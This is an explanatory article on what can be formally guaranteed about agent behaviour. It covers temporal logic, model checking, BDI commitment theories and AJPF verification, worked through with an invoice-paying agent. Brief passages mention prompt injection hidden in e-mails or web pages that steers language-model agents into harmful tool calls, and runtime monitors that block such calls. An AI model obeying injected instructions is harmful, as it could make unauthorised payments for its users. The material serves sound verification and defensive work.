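# What belief-desire-intention agents, reactive agents and rule-bound language-model agents can be guaranteed to do

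## What is a guarantee about an agent's behaviour?

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next, without a person deciding each step. Its architecture is the fixed scheme it uses to turn this information, and whatever it has stored from earlier, into actions. Anyone who gives real work to an agent would like some assurance, beyond a good record so far, that it will never do certain things and will get certain others done. How strong that assurance can be depends a good deal on the architecture.

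A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it is meant to bring about (desires, or goals) and which plans it has adopted (intentions), and it uses these records to choose its actions. Its programmers write the plans in advance. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that the agent's beliefs may be incomplete or wrong.

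A reactive agent acts on its current inputs, keeps little stored state, and does no planning while it runs. The best-known design is subsumption, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in the 1980s. In subsumption, simple behaviours run side by side in layers, and some can override the signals of others.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses successive tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function such as sending a payment. BDI plans and subsumption layers are human-written rules that other people can read, whereas a language model computes its choices from numerical weights. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as statistical pattern matching rather than sound logical inference.

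### The invoice agent

A company might use an agent to pay its bills. Invoices arrive by e-mail, a manager approves some of them, and the agent sends payments through the bank. The agent must never pay an unapproved invoice and must eventually pay every approved one. These two requirements would stay the same whether a developer built the agent as a BDI program, as a set of reactive rules or around a language model.

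To reason about them one needs a description of the agent's runs. A state is a snapshot of everything that matters at one moment, here the position of each invoice. An action, such as sending a payment, leads from one state to the next. A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run. For an invoice x, three facts are enough:

- approved(x) is true from the moment the manager approves x;
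- pay(x) is true in a state that the agent has just entered by sending a payment for x;
- paid(x) is true once the bank has carried the payment out.

Sending and carrying out need separate names because the agent controls only the sending.

### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport named the two basic kinds of requirement, safety and liveness, in 1977. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which the final state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property when every sequence it can produce is in the set.

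A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening part that no continuation can rescue. Writing σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ:

> if σ ∉ P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

P is a liveness property if every finite opening part can still turn out well:

> for every finite α there is some infinite β such that αβ ∈ P.

Many requirements fit neither definition, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement can always be split into two parts, which call for different proofs. To prove the safety part, one shows that no step leads out of the acceptable states. To prove the liveness part, one usually finds a quantity, such as the number of steps left, that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

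Temporal logic gives a compact way to write such properties down. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science, also in 1977, and a handful of operators covers most needs:

- □p, "always p": p holds now and in every later state;
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or in some later state;
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before it;
- p W q, "p weak-until q": the same, except that q may never come, in which case p holds forever.

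With ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", the invoice agent's two requirements become

> ¬pay(x) W approved(x)
>
> □(approved(x) → ◇paid(x))

for every invoice x. Both shapes are common enough to have names: Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of reusable formulas, lists them as precedence and response. Precedence needs the weak operator here. With the ordinary until, the formula would also demand that approval arrive sooner or later, and the manager has to be free to turn an invoice down.

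Suppose that invoice 17 arrives and the agent sends a payment for it without any approval. Those two states already violate the precedence formula, and an approval the next morning does not change that. Suppose instead that the manager approves invoice 17 and a thousand states go by without a payment. The response formula is not yet violated, because the bank may pay in state 1,001, and the same is true after any finite number of states. Only an infinite trace with an approval and no later payment violates it. That guarantee is little use to a supplier, so a business would normally add a deadline. "Paid within 30 days of approval" is a safety property, since any trace that reaches day 31 without a payment has already violated it.

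Some work on language-model agents uses a different convention. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judge it under finite-trace semantics, where "eventually" means "before the trace ends". Under this convention, a finished trace that leaves an approved invoice unpaid does fail the response formula. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

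Neither formula is enough by itself. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, observe that an algorithm can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, and an invoice agent that never pays anybody satisfies precedence. An agent that pays every invoice on arrival satisfies response, provided the bank completes the payments, but it also pays fraudulent invoices. An agent that pays each approved invoice twice satisfies both formulas. A guarantee covers only the specification, the formal statement of what the agent must or must not do, so it does not cover requirements that the specification's writer forgot.

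### Tests, enforcement and proof

The most familiar evidence about an agent comes from running it many times and counting failures. A single bad run refutes the claim that an agent always behaves well. Dantas and colleagues cite a safety benchmark of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 popular language-model agents scored above 60 per cent, which is enough to show that none of those agents is guaranteed to behave safely in every case.

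Good test results establish much less. If the invoice agent handled 2,000 independently drawn test invoices without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be about 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. At 10,000 invoices a month, a violation rate that high would mean 15 wrong payments a month. The bound also applies only if real invoices resemble the test invoices, and they don't when somebody writes an invoice to fool the agent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction hidden in an e-mail or web page can steer an agent into a harmful series of tool calls, each of which looks ordinary.

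Enforcement acts on a run while it is happening. A monitor, a program outside the agent's decision process, watches the agent's actions and can block or change them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents one such system, Agent-C, in which developers write temporal rules and the system checks tool calls against them while the language model is still generating the calls. It can therefore catch some violations before a call runs. A monitor that reads the payment log afterwards can detect the violation on invoice 17, but only after the money has been sent.

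A monitor sees only a finite part of the trace, so it can detect a violation of precedence, but it can detect a violation of response only if the response has a deadline. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as an example of a property that a monitor can check by looking back over the trace. A monitor can check for an overdue payment in the same way, but detecting it does not ensure that the payment is made. For systems that contain a language model, where verifying the whole system in advance is currently impractical, *SoK* treats runtime checking as complementary assurance, not as a replacement for that verification.

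Proof gives the strongest guarantee because it covers every run the system could produce, including runs that have never been tested or observed. It requires a description of the system precise enough to reason about. Mathematicians can construct such proofs by hand, but this has turned out to be very slow for large programs. The main automatic alternative is model checking.

### Model checking on a small graph

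Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France published the founding papers on model checking in 1981. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) explains that a model checker takes a finite graph of states and a temporal-logic formula, searches the graph exhaustively, and either reports that the formula holds or gives a run that breaks it.

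The states that a single invoice can pass through form a graph small enough to search by eye. A correct agent uses states s0 to s3, while state s4 occurs only in a faulty version.

| State | What holds for invoice x | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | arrived, not approved | s0 (still waiting), s1 (manager approves) |
| s1 | approved | s2 (agent sends payment) |
| s2 | approved, pay | s3 (bank pays), s1 (bank rejects the transfer) |
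| s3 | approved, paid | s3 (nothing more happens) |
| s4 | pay, not approved | s4 |

Whether a payment violates precedence depends on what came before it. Baier and Katoen give the similar example of a cash machine that may hand out money only after a correct PIN, which is not a condition on any single state. The usual solution is to store the relevant history in the state. Lamport notes that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, a condition that holds in all reachable states. Here approved(x) stays true once the manager has set it, so precedence means that no reachable state has pay(x) without approved(x).

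The search starts at s0, follows each arrow to a state it has not yet visited, tests the condition there, and stops when no new states remain. It visits s0, s1, s2 and s3, and pay(x) appears only in s2, where approved(x) also holds. The agent has infinitely many possible runs, because the invoice may wait in s0 for any number of steps and the bank may reject the transfer any number of times. But every run passes only through these four states, so testing the condition in each of them is enough to check every run.

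Suppose a programmer now adds a shortcut that pays at once if the invoice contains the word "approved". This adds an arrow from s0 to s4. The search reaches s4, the condition fails, and the model checker prints the path s0, s4 as a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues regard these counterexamples as invaluable for debugging, and report that some people use model checking only to get them.

Checking the response property requires a search for loops. Even in the correct version, the run s0, s1, s2, s1, s2, … can go on forever, with the bank rejecting every transfer, so paid(x) never becomes true. The formula therefore fails, although nothing is wrong with the agent. It holds if we add an environment assumption, which is a stated condition on the world outside the agent. Here we assume that if the agent sends the payment infinitely often, the bank carries it out at least once. Any run that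 reaches s1 and never leads to payment would have to alternate between s1 and s2 forever, and the assumption rules that out. The agent therefore pays every approved invoice, provided that the assumption about the bank is true. Liveness results about agents very often depend on an environment assumption of this kind.

The number of possible states is a persistent difficulty. Ten invoices that move independently through four states each have 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million, which is about as many as Clarke and colleagues considered manageable by plain enumeration. Twenty invoices have about a trillion. Researchers have spent decades working on ways around this "state explosion", chiefly by leaving out detail that does not affect the property being checked, as the single-invoice graph does.

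A person drew the graph, so it may also differ from the program that pays the bills. Dennis and colleagues distinguish ordinary model checking, which examines all executions of a model, from program model checking, which examines all executions of the program itself. Program model checking removes this source of error but typically runs much more slowly.

The diagram is even harder to draw for a language-model agent. The model's input text is part of the state, and nobody can work out from the weights which tool call will follow each possible input. The cautious approach is to draw an arrow for every call the model could conceivably make. This restores the arrow from s0 to s4, so the proof of precedence fails unless something outside the model removes that arrow by refusing unapproved payments. The same approach also adds an arrow from s1 back to itself, for runs in which the model never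 makes the payment call, and refusing calls does not remove it.

### What to ask of a claimed guarantee

A claim that an agent is "verified" needs to specify which property was verified, because small differences in wording can matter a great deal. For autonomous systems, Dennis and colleagues replace "nothing bad ever happens" (□¬bad) with "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening" (□B¬bad, where B means the agent believes). They acknowledge that the resulting guarantee covers the system's decisions and not its effects on the world. If a clerk enters a false approval, the invoice agent can satisfy the belief version and still pay an invoice that no manager approved.

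A guarantee also depends on what was checked, which may be a hand-drawn model, the running program, a monitor or a recorded trace. A result about one of these does not automatically hold for another. Guarantees also differ in which runs they cover. A proof covers every run of the object analysed, a monitor covers the runs whose actions pass through it, and a test covers the runs in the sample, though statistics may support conclusions about other runs.

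Readers most easily miss the assumptions. Dennis and colleagues warn that assumptions about the real world can be so deeply embedded in a model that even its builders may not notice them. The guarantee for the invoice agent assumes at least that the bank does not reject a payment forever, that only the manager can set approved(x), and that no payment leaves the company by a route missing from the graph.

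## How does a BDI agent choose, and what does the design promise by itself?

The graph for a single invoice shows which steps an agent may take, but not how the agent chooses one. A BDI agent chooses using a plan library, which programmers write for each job, and an interpreter, which stays the same from job to job and picks the plan to run at each moment. The interpreter picks plans in a way based on a philosopher's account of how people decide what to do.

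### Intention as commitment

Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that an intention is more than a belief combined with a desire. He treated intentions as partial plans that a person is committed to carrying out. Someone who has decided to take the eight o'clock train to Leeds tomorrow may still feel like staying at home, but she has stopped weighing whether to go. She has to work out how to reach the station. If a colleague proposes a breakfast meeting at eight, she declines without reconsidering the trip, and if the railway cancels the train, she looks up the next one. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) includes these roles among the requirements for a formal theory of intention: an intention poses problems that the agent must solve, it rules out incompatible intentions, and the agent keeps track of whether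 its attempts succeed.

Commitment matters because thinking takes time. A traveller who reconsidered her whole plan every time the weather changed would miss her train. The drawback of commitment is that she will sometimes stick to a plan she would have rejected if she had reconsidered it.

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky of SRI International, a California research institute, turned this idea into software with the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), introduced in 1987. PRS used procedures that people had written in advance. It began one that suited the situation and filled in the details while acting, whereas conventional planning programs worked out a complete sequence of actions before starting. The best-known application of PRS was fault detection in the Space Shuttle's thruster system. That version had over 100 procedures, plus more than 25 for choosing among them, and kept track of over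 1,000 facts about the thrusters. Later work at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute led to dMARS, an extended version written in C++.

In these systems, an intention is a plan that the program has started but not finished. Commitment is therefore simple to implement, because the interpreter continues with an adopted plan without comparing it with the alternatives again at every step.

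### One cycle of the interpreter

Anand Rao, Georgeff's colleague in Australia, reduced the PRS approach to a small programming language in 1996. He named it AgentSpeak(L), and most people now call it AgentSpeak. Each plan has the form

> trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, such as a new belief (+) or a new goal (+!). The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body is a list of steps, each of which is either an action or a subgoal, marked with an exclamation mark. Jason, a widely used interpreter for an extended version of the language, repeats roughly this cycle:

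1. It reads whatever new information has arrived.
2. It updates the beliefs, and records each change as an event.
3. It picks one event from those waiting.
4. It looks for plans whose trigger matches the event, and keeps those whose guard follows from the current beliefs.
5. It adopts one of them. A plan for an outside event starts a new intention. A plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that posted the subgoal, so that an intention is a stack of unfinished plans.
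6. It picks one intention and executes one step of it.

If the action fails, or if no plan for a subgoal has a guard that holds, the interpreter posts a failure event (−!), which the programmer can write plans to handle. If there is no such plan, the plan that posted the subgoal also fails. If no plan further down the stack can recover, the interpreter abandons the whole intention.

During its cycle, the agent chooses which event to handle, which plan to adopt and which intention to advance. Rao left these choices to selection functions, which a developer can replace. By default, Jason takes the oldest event, adopts the first suitable plan in the program text, and advances the intentions in turn. A different function might always select other work, so an approved invoice could wait forever even if the plans contained no errors.

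The interpreter also does not predict what a plan will lead to before adopting it, so an agent may spend the last of the company's money on the first invoice in the queue even though a more important one is due that afternoon.

### The invoice agent in four plans

An AgentSpeak version of the invoice agent can be very short. X stands for any invoice, and "not" means the agent has no such belief.

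```
A   +invoice(X)  : not approved(X)            <- ask_manager(X).
B   +approved(X) : invoice(X)                 <- !settle(X).
C   +!settle(X)  : approved(X) & not paid(X)  <- pay(X).
D   -!settle(X)  : approved(X) & not paid(X)  <- !settle(X).
```

Suppose the action pay(X) lasts until the bank replies. It succeeds if the bank carries out the payment and fails if the bank rejects it. The agent then handles invoice 17 as follows, with idle cycles left out.

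| Cycle | Event | Plan | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +invoice(17): the e-mail arrives | A | ask_manager(17) |
| 2 | +approved(17): the manager approves | B | post the goal settle(17) |
| 3 | +!settle(17) | C | pay(17) |
| 4 | −!settle(17): the bank rejects the transfer | D | post the goal settle(17) again |
| 5 | +!settle(17) | C | pay(17) |

This time the bank pays. The agent adds paid(17) to its beliefs, and the interpreter removes the finished plans from the stack. Cycles 3 to 5 are the loop between s1 and s2 in the earlier graph.

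The four plans are enough to show that this agent satisfies precedence, at least as far as its beliefs are correct, because only plan C contains a payment and its guard requires approved(X). However, the interpreter tests the guard when it adopts the plan, and it may advance several other intentions before it reaches pay(X). If managers could withdraw an approval, the agent might send a payment just after a withdrawal. The earlier graph made approval permanent, so the problem does not arise here, but a programmer who dropped that assumption would have to test for approval again immediately before paying.

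Plan D can pay an invoice twice without violating either formula. If the bank pays but its confirmation gets lost, pay(17) may time out and count as a failure. The agent still has no belief that invoice 17 is paid, so plan D starts a second payment.

### Persistent goals

Plan D keeps trying until the agent believes that the invoice is paid. Logicians have asked what such persistence achieves in general. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), approached the question by stating the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. In the notation of Creel and colleagues, with the agent's name left out, an agent has φ as a persistent goal when

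> CHOOSE(LATER φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(LATER φ))

BEL means that the agent believes something, and LATER φ means that φ is false now but will be true at some point. BEFORE(p, q) means that if q ever comes true, p comes true first. So the agent has chosen a future in which φ comes true, believes that φ is not yet true, and will not give up that choice until it believes that φ is true or never will be.

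Cohen and Levesque then define intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents, so a clerk who pays the right invoice by pressing the wrong key has not carried out an intention to pay it.

They also proved that an agent with a persistent goal to achieve φ will succeed under three conditions: it holds no persistent goal forever, it never comes to believe φ impossible, and it is "competent" about φ, meaning that it believes φ only when φ is true. The agent must eventually drop the goal, and it may do so only if it believes φ is achieved or impossible. Since it never believes φ impossible, it must come to believe φ is achieved, and because it is competent, φ is then true.

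Munindar Singh objected in 1992 that nothing in this argument requires the agent to do anything. On these assumptions, if an invoice agent had a persistent goal that the bank abolish its fees, the bank would abolish them even if the agent did nothing. The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that every persistent goal comes to an end, and for a goal beyond the agent's influence, that amounts to assuming success. Creel and colleagues respond by also assuming that the agent does not put off acting forever. Unless it comes to believe the goal impossible, it must eventually intend a particular action that it believes will bring φ about, and the action succeeds if that belief is correct.

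Another of Singh's objections applies to plan D. By definition, an agent has a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is still unachieved. An agent that has just sent a payment therefore cannot have the persistent goal of having just sent one, so an immediate second attempt would not count as intentional. Creel and colleagues solve this by attaching an expected outcome to every intended action. The agent intends to send a payment that the bank accepts, and the first attempt did not achieve that.

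### Three ways of keeping an intention

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goal, rather than defining it in terms of them. They also replaced Cohen and Levesque's single line of time with a tree. The past is fixed, but several branches lead from each moment into the future, and the agent chooses among them by acting. The operator "optional" means that a formula is true on at least one branch, and "inevitable" means that it is true on all of them. An agent that does not know which situation it is in considers several such trees possible and believes whatever is true in all of them.

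This arrangement separates what the agent can choose from what the world decides. One axiom states that an agent that intends a single basic action will perform it:

> INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

Here "does" covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. A payment that the bank rejects therefore still counts.

Rao and Georgeff then defined three commitment strategies. In the formulas below, W is the weak "until" they use, and I stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ inevitably come true at some point.

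> blind: I → inevitable(I W BEL(φ))
>
> single-minded: I → inevitable(I W (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))
>
> open-minded: I → inevitable(I W (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes that φ is true. A single-minded agent may also drop it if it stops believing that φ is possible, for example when the supplier has closed its bank account. An open-minded agent may drop it when φ is no longer one of its goals, perhaps because the company has cancelled the order. In this logic, an agent can have a possible outcome as a goal only if it believes that outcome is possible. So an open-minded agent may drop the intention whenever a single-minded agent may.

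A few words in the invoice agent's program determine which of these strategies it follows. As written, plan D is close to blind commitment because it tries again after every rejection. If the programmer adds "not account_closed(X)" to the guards of plans C and D, the agent gives up once it learns that the account is closed.

What does each kind of agent achieve? Rao and Georgeff add an axiom against endless delay, according to which every intention comes to an end on every branch:

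> INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

A blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that it has achieved φ. On each branch it either comes to believe φ or keeps the intention forever, and the axiom excludes the second possibility. The same holds for a single-minded agent if it keeps believing φ is possible until it believes φ is achieved, and for an open-minded agent if it keeps φ as a goal until then. These results are only about what the agent believes. To conclude that φ actually comes true, we must also assume that the agent is competent, and Rao and Georgeff concede that real agents often find this condition difficult to meet.

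The theorem depends on the axiom against endless delay as much as Cohen and Levesque's proof depends on the matching assumption. If the bank rejects every transfer, plan D maintains the intention forever, so the agent violates the axiom and the theorem does not apply to it. A blindly committed agent that did satisfy the axiom in that situation would eventually have to believe, falsely, that it had paid. The proof of response for the graph of the invoice's states needed an assumption about the bank. The logical theorem replaces it with an assumption about the agent's own intentions, which is harder to justify because no agent can make a bank cooperate by dropping an intention.

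Rao and Georgeff wrote that their first theorems were "not as useful as one would like", because the proofs never use the axiom that links intention to action, and because an agent cannot enforce the extra conditions on single-minded and open-minded commitment. Their third theorem is an improvement. It concerns a single-minded agent that intends every action it performs and keeps its beliefs about φ while it acts. Such an agent starts out believing φ possible. Each intended action preserves that belief, so the condition in the earlier theorem is met, and the agent eventually believes that it has achieved φ. If it is also competent, it does achieve φ. Rao and Georgeff think it reasonable to expect an agent to keep its beliefs in this way "in a world free of surprises", but a company's inbox is not usually free of surprises.

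### Side effects and unlimited inference

Critics of both logics object that they give an agent attitudes no sensible agent would have. In the standard example, a dental patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. The distinction matters in practice because an agent keeps pursuing what it intends. If the invoice agent intended the lower bank balance that follows from a payment, it would have a reason to pay again when a refund restored the balance.

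Cohen and Levesque require the agent to believe that every future it chooses is possible, so it also chooses whatever it believes to be inevitable. According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque's agent can avoid intending the side effects of its actions only if it might at some time stop believing that they will follow. A patient who intends to see a dentist and is permanently convinced that it will hurt would therefore also intend the pain.

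Rao and Georgeff loosen the connection between beliefs and goals. Each world the agent believes possible must have a goal world that contains some of that world's branches, but there may also be goal worlds that match no belief, and the filling may not hurt in one of them. An agent has a goal only if it holds in every goal world, so the pain is then not a goal, however firmly the agent believes the filling will hurt. This settles the dentist case, although the extra worlds look more like a technical device than a description of anybody's aims.

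In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes and intends every logically valid formula. Its beliefs and intentions are also closed under implication, so if it intends φ and intends that φ implies ψ, it intends ψ. No program has the time to draw all these conclusions. This is the problem of unlimited inference, which logicians call logical omniscience. Rao and Georgeff mention a weaker semantics that would partly relieve the problem, but they keep the traditional one. Creel and colleagues admit that their revision of Cohen and Levesque's theory still suffers from full omniscience and from some of the side-effect problem.

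The objection is weaker if the logic serves as a specification, one of the uses Cohen and Levesque had in mind. A designer can use the logic to work out what follows from an agent's attitudes, while the program only compares guards with a finite list of beliefs. But then someone has to show that the program meets the specification.

### From the logics to running programs

Rao and Georgeff (1995) observed in *BDI Agents* that theories of rational agents and their implementations had for some years developed "with little or no connection between them". Critics added that the logics behind the theories lacked complete axiom systems, required too much computation, and had little practical relevance.

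In the logical theory, a blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes φ. AgentSpeak has no such rule. The interpreter treats the invoice agent's goal settle(17) as achieved when the body of plan C has finished, whatever the agent believes about paid(17). If a programmer changes pay(X) so that it succeeds as soon as the bank receives the order, the body finishes, the intention disappears, and a rejection an hour later triggers nothing. The agent has dropped an intention that the logical theory would have made it keep, and a reader can't tell this from the program text without knowing how pay(X) reports success. Some later BDI languages therefore include declarative goals, which describe the state to be reached and persist until the agent believes it has reached it.

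Rao designed AgentSpeak(L) to narrow the gap between formal models and working systems, starting from the programs. The language is small enough for its rules to be stated exactly, and an interpreter can run it, so a proof about the rules also applies to any correct interpreter. In *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)*, d'Inverno and Luck (1998) still saw a gap between the formal models and the systems in use. They identified some omissions in Rao's account and developed a more detailed formal model of the language. Other researchers have since given AgentSpeak a full formal semantics and studied how it relates to the BDI logics.

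Dropping a goal also requires more detail than the three commitment strategies provide. If the company cancels an order while the payment is under way, the agent has to stop plan C, deal with any subgoals and perhaps recall the transfer. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* gives exact rules for aborting and suspending all the common types of goal. Such rules are much closer to what an interpreter does than axioms about possible worlds are, so they are a better starting point for proofs about programs, though the logics remain useful for stating what to prove.

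### What every BDI program inherits

A correct interpreter executes only steps that occur in the body of some plan in its library, whatever the plans contain. It adopts a plan only after the plan's trigger has matched an event and its guard has followed from the agent's beliefs. This is stricter than the axiom linking intention to action, which, as Rao and Georgeff point out, leaves the agent free to do things it does not intend. If no plan in the library changes a supplier's bank details, the invoice agent will never change them, and a reader can confirm that no such plan exists by searching the library's text. The restriction applies to kinds of action and not to their details, so the library allows pay(X) for any X that the agent believes to be an approved invoice, including one that a fraudster has slipped past the manager. The restriction also assumes a fixed library. Some interpreters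 let a program acquire plans during a run, and an agent whose plans come from a language model needs a separate check on them.

A developer can also inspect the reasons for each choice. For the second payment of invoice 17, the interpreter can record the event (+!settle(17)), the plan (C), the beliefs that satisfied the guard, and the plans beneath it in the stack, which lead back to the manager's approval. If the belief that the manager approved was false, an auditor can trace its source. The record is the actual basis of the choice, because the interpreter used nothing else, but it does not show that the payment was right.

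The design does not guarantee any particular safety property, because that depends on the plans. If the shortcut that pays any invoice containing the word "approved" were added as a fifth plan, the interpreter would run it like the other four. The design also does not guarantee that approved invoices get paid, even with a reliable bank and selection functions that leave nothing waiting. If the manager approves invoice 18 from a paper copy before the e-mail arrives, the event +approved(18) matches plan B, but the agent has no belief invoice(18) yet, so the guard fails and the interpreter discards the event. When the e-mail arrives, the guard of plan A also fails, because invoice 18 is already approved. No plan posts the goal settle(18), so the supplier is never paid. The earlier graph could not reveal this mistake, because every invoice in it arrives before its approval. Program model checking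 can find the mistake if the check covers both orders of arrival.

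## What can be proved about a particular BDI program?

A tester could find the fault with invoice 18 in a single run, but only by thinking to test an approval that arrives before the e-mail. With a program model checker, nobody has to think of that case, because the checker works through every order of events that its set-up allows.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a program model checker for BDI languages. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) describes the work behind it as the first comprehensive approach to verifying BDI programs. Much of the published work uses AJPF with GWENDOLEN, a language whose plans have the same trigger, guard and body structure as AgentSpeak's. GWENDOLEN also has declarative goals, so an agent with the goal paid(17) would not drop it just because the bank had accepted the order.

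### Running one program in every possible way

In AJPF, an interpreter written in Java executes the GWENDOLEN program. The interpreter itself runs on Java PathFinder, a Java virtual machine that explores a program's different possible runs, where an ordinary one would execute the program once. Java PathFinder records each point at which the run could have continued differently. When it reaches the end of a run, or a state it has already visited, it goes back to the latest point with an untried branch and takes that branch.

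Most of the branching comes from outside the agent. A GWENDOLEN agent regularly polls its sensors for percepts, the items of information they can report. During a check, a small Java program replaces the sensors and chooses at random which percepts to deliver. Java PathFinder treats each random choice as a branching point and follows every outcome, so the check covers every combination of percepts.

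If a programmer rewrote the invoice agent in GWENDOLEN, it would have two relevant percepts before any payment, invoice(18) and approved(18). Each time it looked, it could find any of four combinations of them. On one branch, the approval arrives without the invoice and the e-mail follows, and the checker prints that run as a counterexample.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation before the agent runs it, so the check does not slow the agent down. But if the interpreter departs from the official rules of the language, AJPF's proof applies to the program as the interpreter runs it. Yang and Holvoet list the interpreter's faithfulness to those rules among the difficulties of the approach.

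### Properties about beliefs, goals and actions

A user writes the property in temporal logic with five extra operators. Dennis and colleagues define them by what the interpreter has stored at a given moment:

- B f: the fact f follows from the agent's beliefs, as the language computes this;
- G f: f is among the agent's goals;
- I f: f is among the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it;
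- A f: f was the last action that changed the environment, and this agent took it;
- P f: f is true in the simulated environment.

The invoice agent's two requirements could then read

> □(A pay(x) → B approved(x))
>
> □(B approved(x) → ◇B paid(x))

The first formula is slightly stricter than precedence. Because pay(x) stays true until another action changes the environment, the formula fails if the manager withdraws the approval just after the payment.

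These operators avoid two of the problems with the BDI logics. Rao and Georgeff's ideal agent believes every logical truth, whereas B approved(17) is true only if approved(17) is in the program's belief base or the program's own rules derive it. The formula also describes the program's data directly, so nobody has to show that the program matches a theory of possible worlds.

The language also cannot express "for every invoice", so the user has to write the formula out for each invoice in the check. The search needs a finite number of different states. If an interpreter kept every failed attempt of plan D on the stack, each rejection by the bank would create a new state and the search would never finish.

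Dennis and colleagues replace □¬bad with □B¬bad because a claim about the agent's beliefs can be proved without modelling the physical world. To prove □¬bad for a spacecraft, they would need a model of its engines, fuel and orbit, and the proof would be only as good as that model. To prove □B¬bad, they need the program and a list of the percepts it can receive. The proof shows that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, whether its percepts are true or false. Proving that the chosen option is in fact safe requires further assumptions about the sensors and the machinery.

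Dennis and colleagues think this is often the right question, because an autonomous system typically takes over from a human pilot or operator. A certifying body would want to know whether the agent decides as a competent person would on the same information. We do not usually blame a pilot for trusting an instrument she had no reason to doubt.

The exact wording of a belief property matters. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that is the weaker formula □¬B bad. An agent with no information about its engines satisfies the paraphrase, since it believes nothing about them, but not □B¬bad, which requires it to believe that nothing is wrong.

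### A satellite that repairs its own fuel line

The most detailed results from Dennis and colleagues concern satellites in low Earth orbit. Such a satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so it helps if the satellite can operate on its own between passes. Each satellite had to move to its place in a formation and stay there. It had thrusters along the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines, and had to switch lines if one broke.

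Conventional control software steered the satellite. A separate abstraction engine turned measurements such as fuel pressure into statements such as "thruster x is broken", and a GWENDOLEN agent used these statements to decide what to do. AJPF checked only the GWENDOLEN agent. The team could tell from the abstraction engine's code which statements the agent might receive.

The developers had not written this code with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program introduced hardware faults, and on a physical test rig, where they could push the satellites off course by hand. AJPF nevertheless found situations that the plans did not handle. In one, the agent had already aborted a manoeuvre when it received a report that a thruster had just broken. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired reported a fault again. The developers added plans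 for these cases, and the results below are for the corrected program.

| What the check covered | What AJPF proved about the agent | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, thrusters x, y and z can fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
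| One satellite, only thruster x can fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Leader of four satellites forming a line | It eventually believes that the line has formed | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| One follower in the line | It eventually believes it has told the leader that it is in position | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| Leader, changing from a square to a line | Whenever it believes the square has formed, it eventually believes the line has formed | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

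Each of these results has the form "if certain assumptions hold, then the agent eventually believes something". Without the assumptions they would all fail, because the random environment includes runs in which the satellite asks for a route and never receives one. For the first result, the team assumed that every request for a route succeeds and that following the route eventually leads the agent to believe it has arrived:

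> PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds → ◇B maintaining(middle)

The assumptions serve the same purpose as the earlier one about the bank. They appear in the theorem, where an engineer can read and challenge them, rather than in a simulator's code.

When all three thrusters can fail, the result is weak, since an agent satisfies it just by believing that a thruster is broken. The stronger result, that the agent recovers and holds its position, needs two more assumptions: that switching fuel lines eventually makes the agent believe the thruster works, and that a broken thruster never leads it to abort. The second assumption is a large concession, because it excludes every run in which a broken thruster makes the agent give up. Even with both assumptions, the team could check the stronger result only for thruster x.

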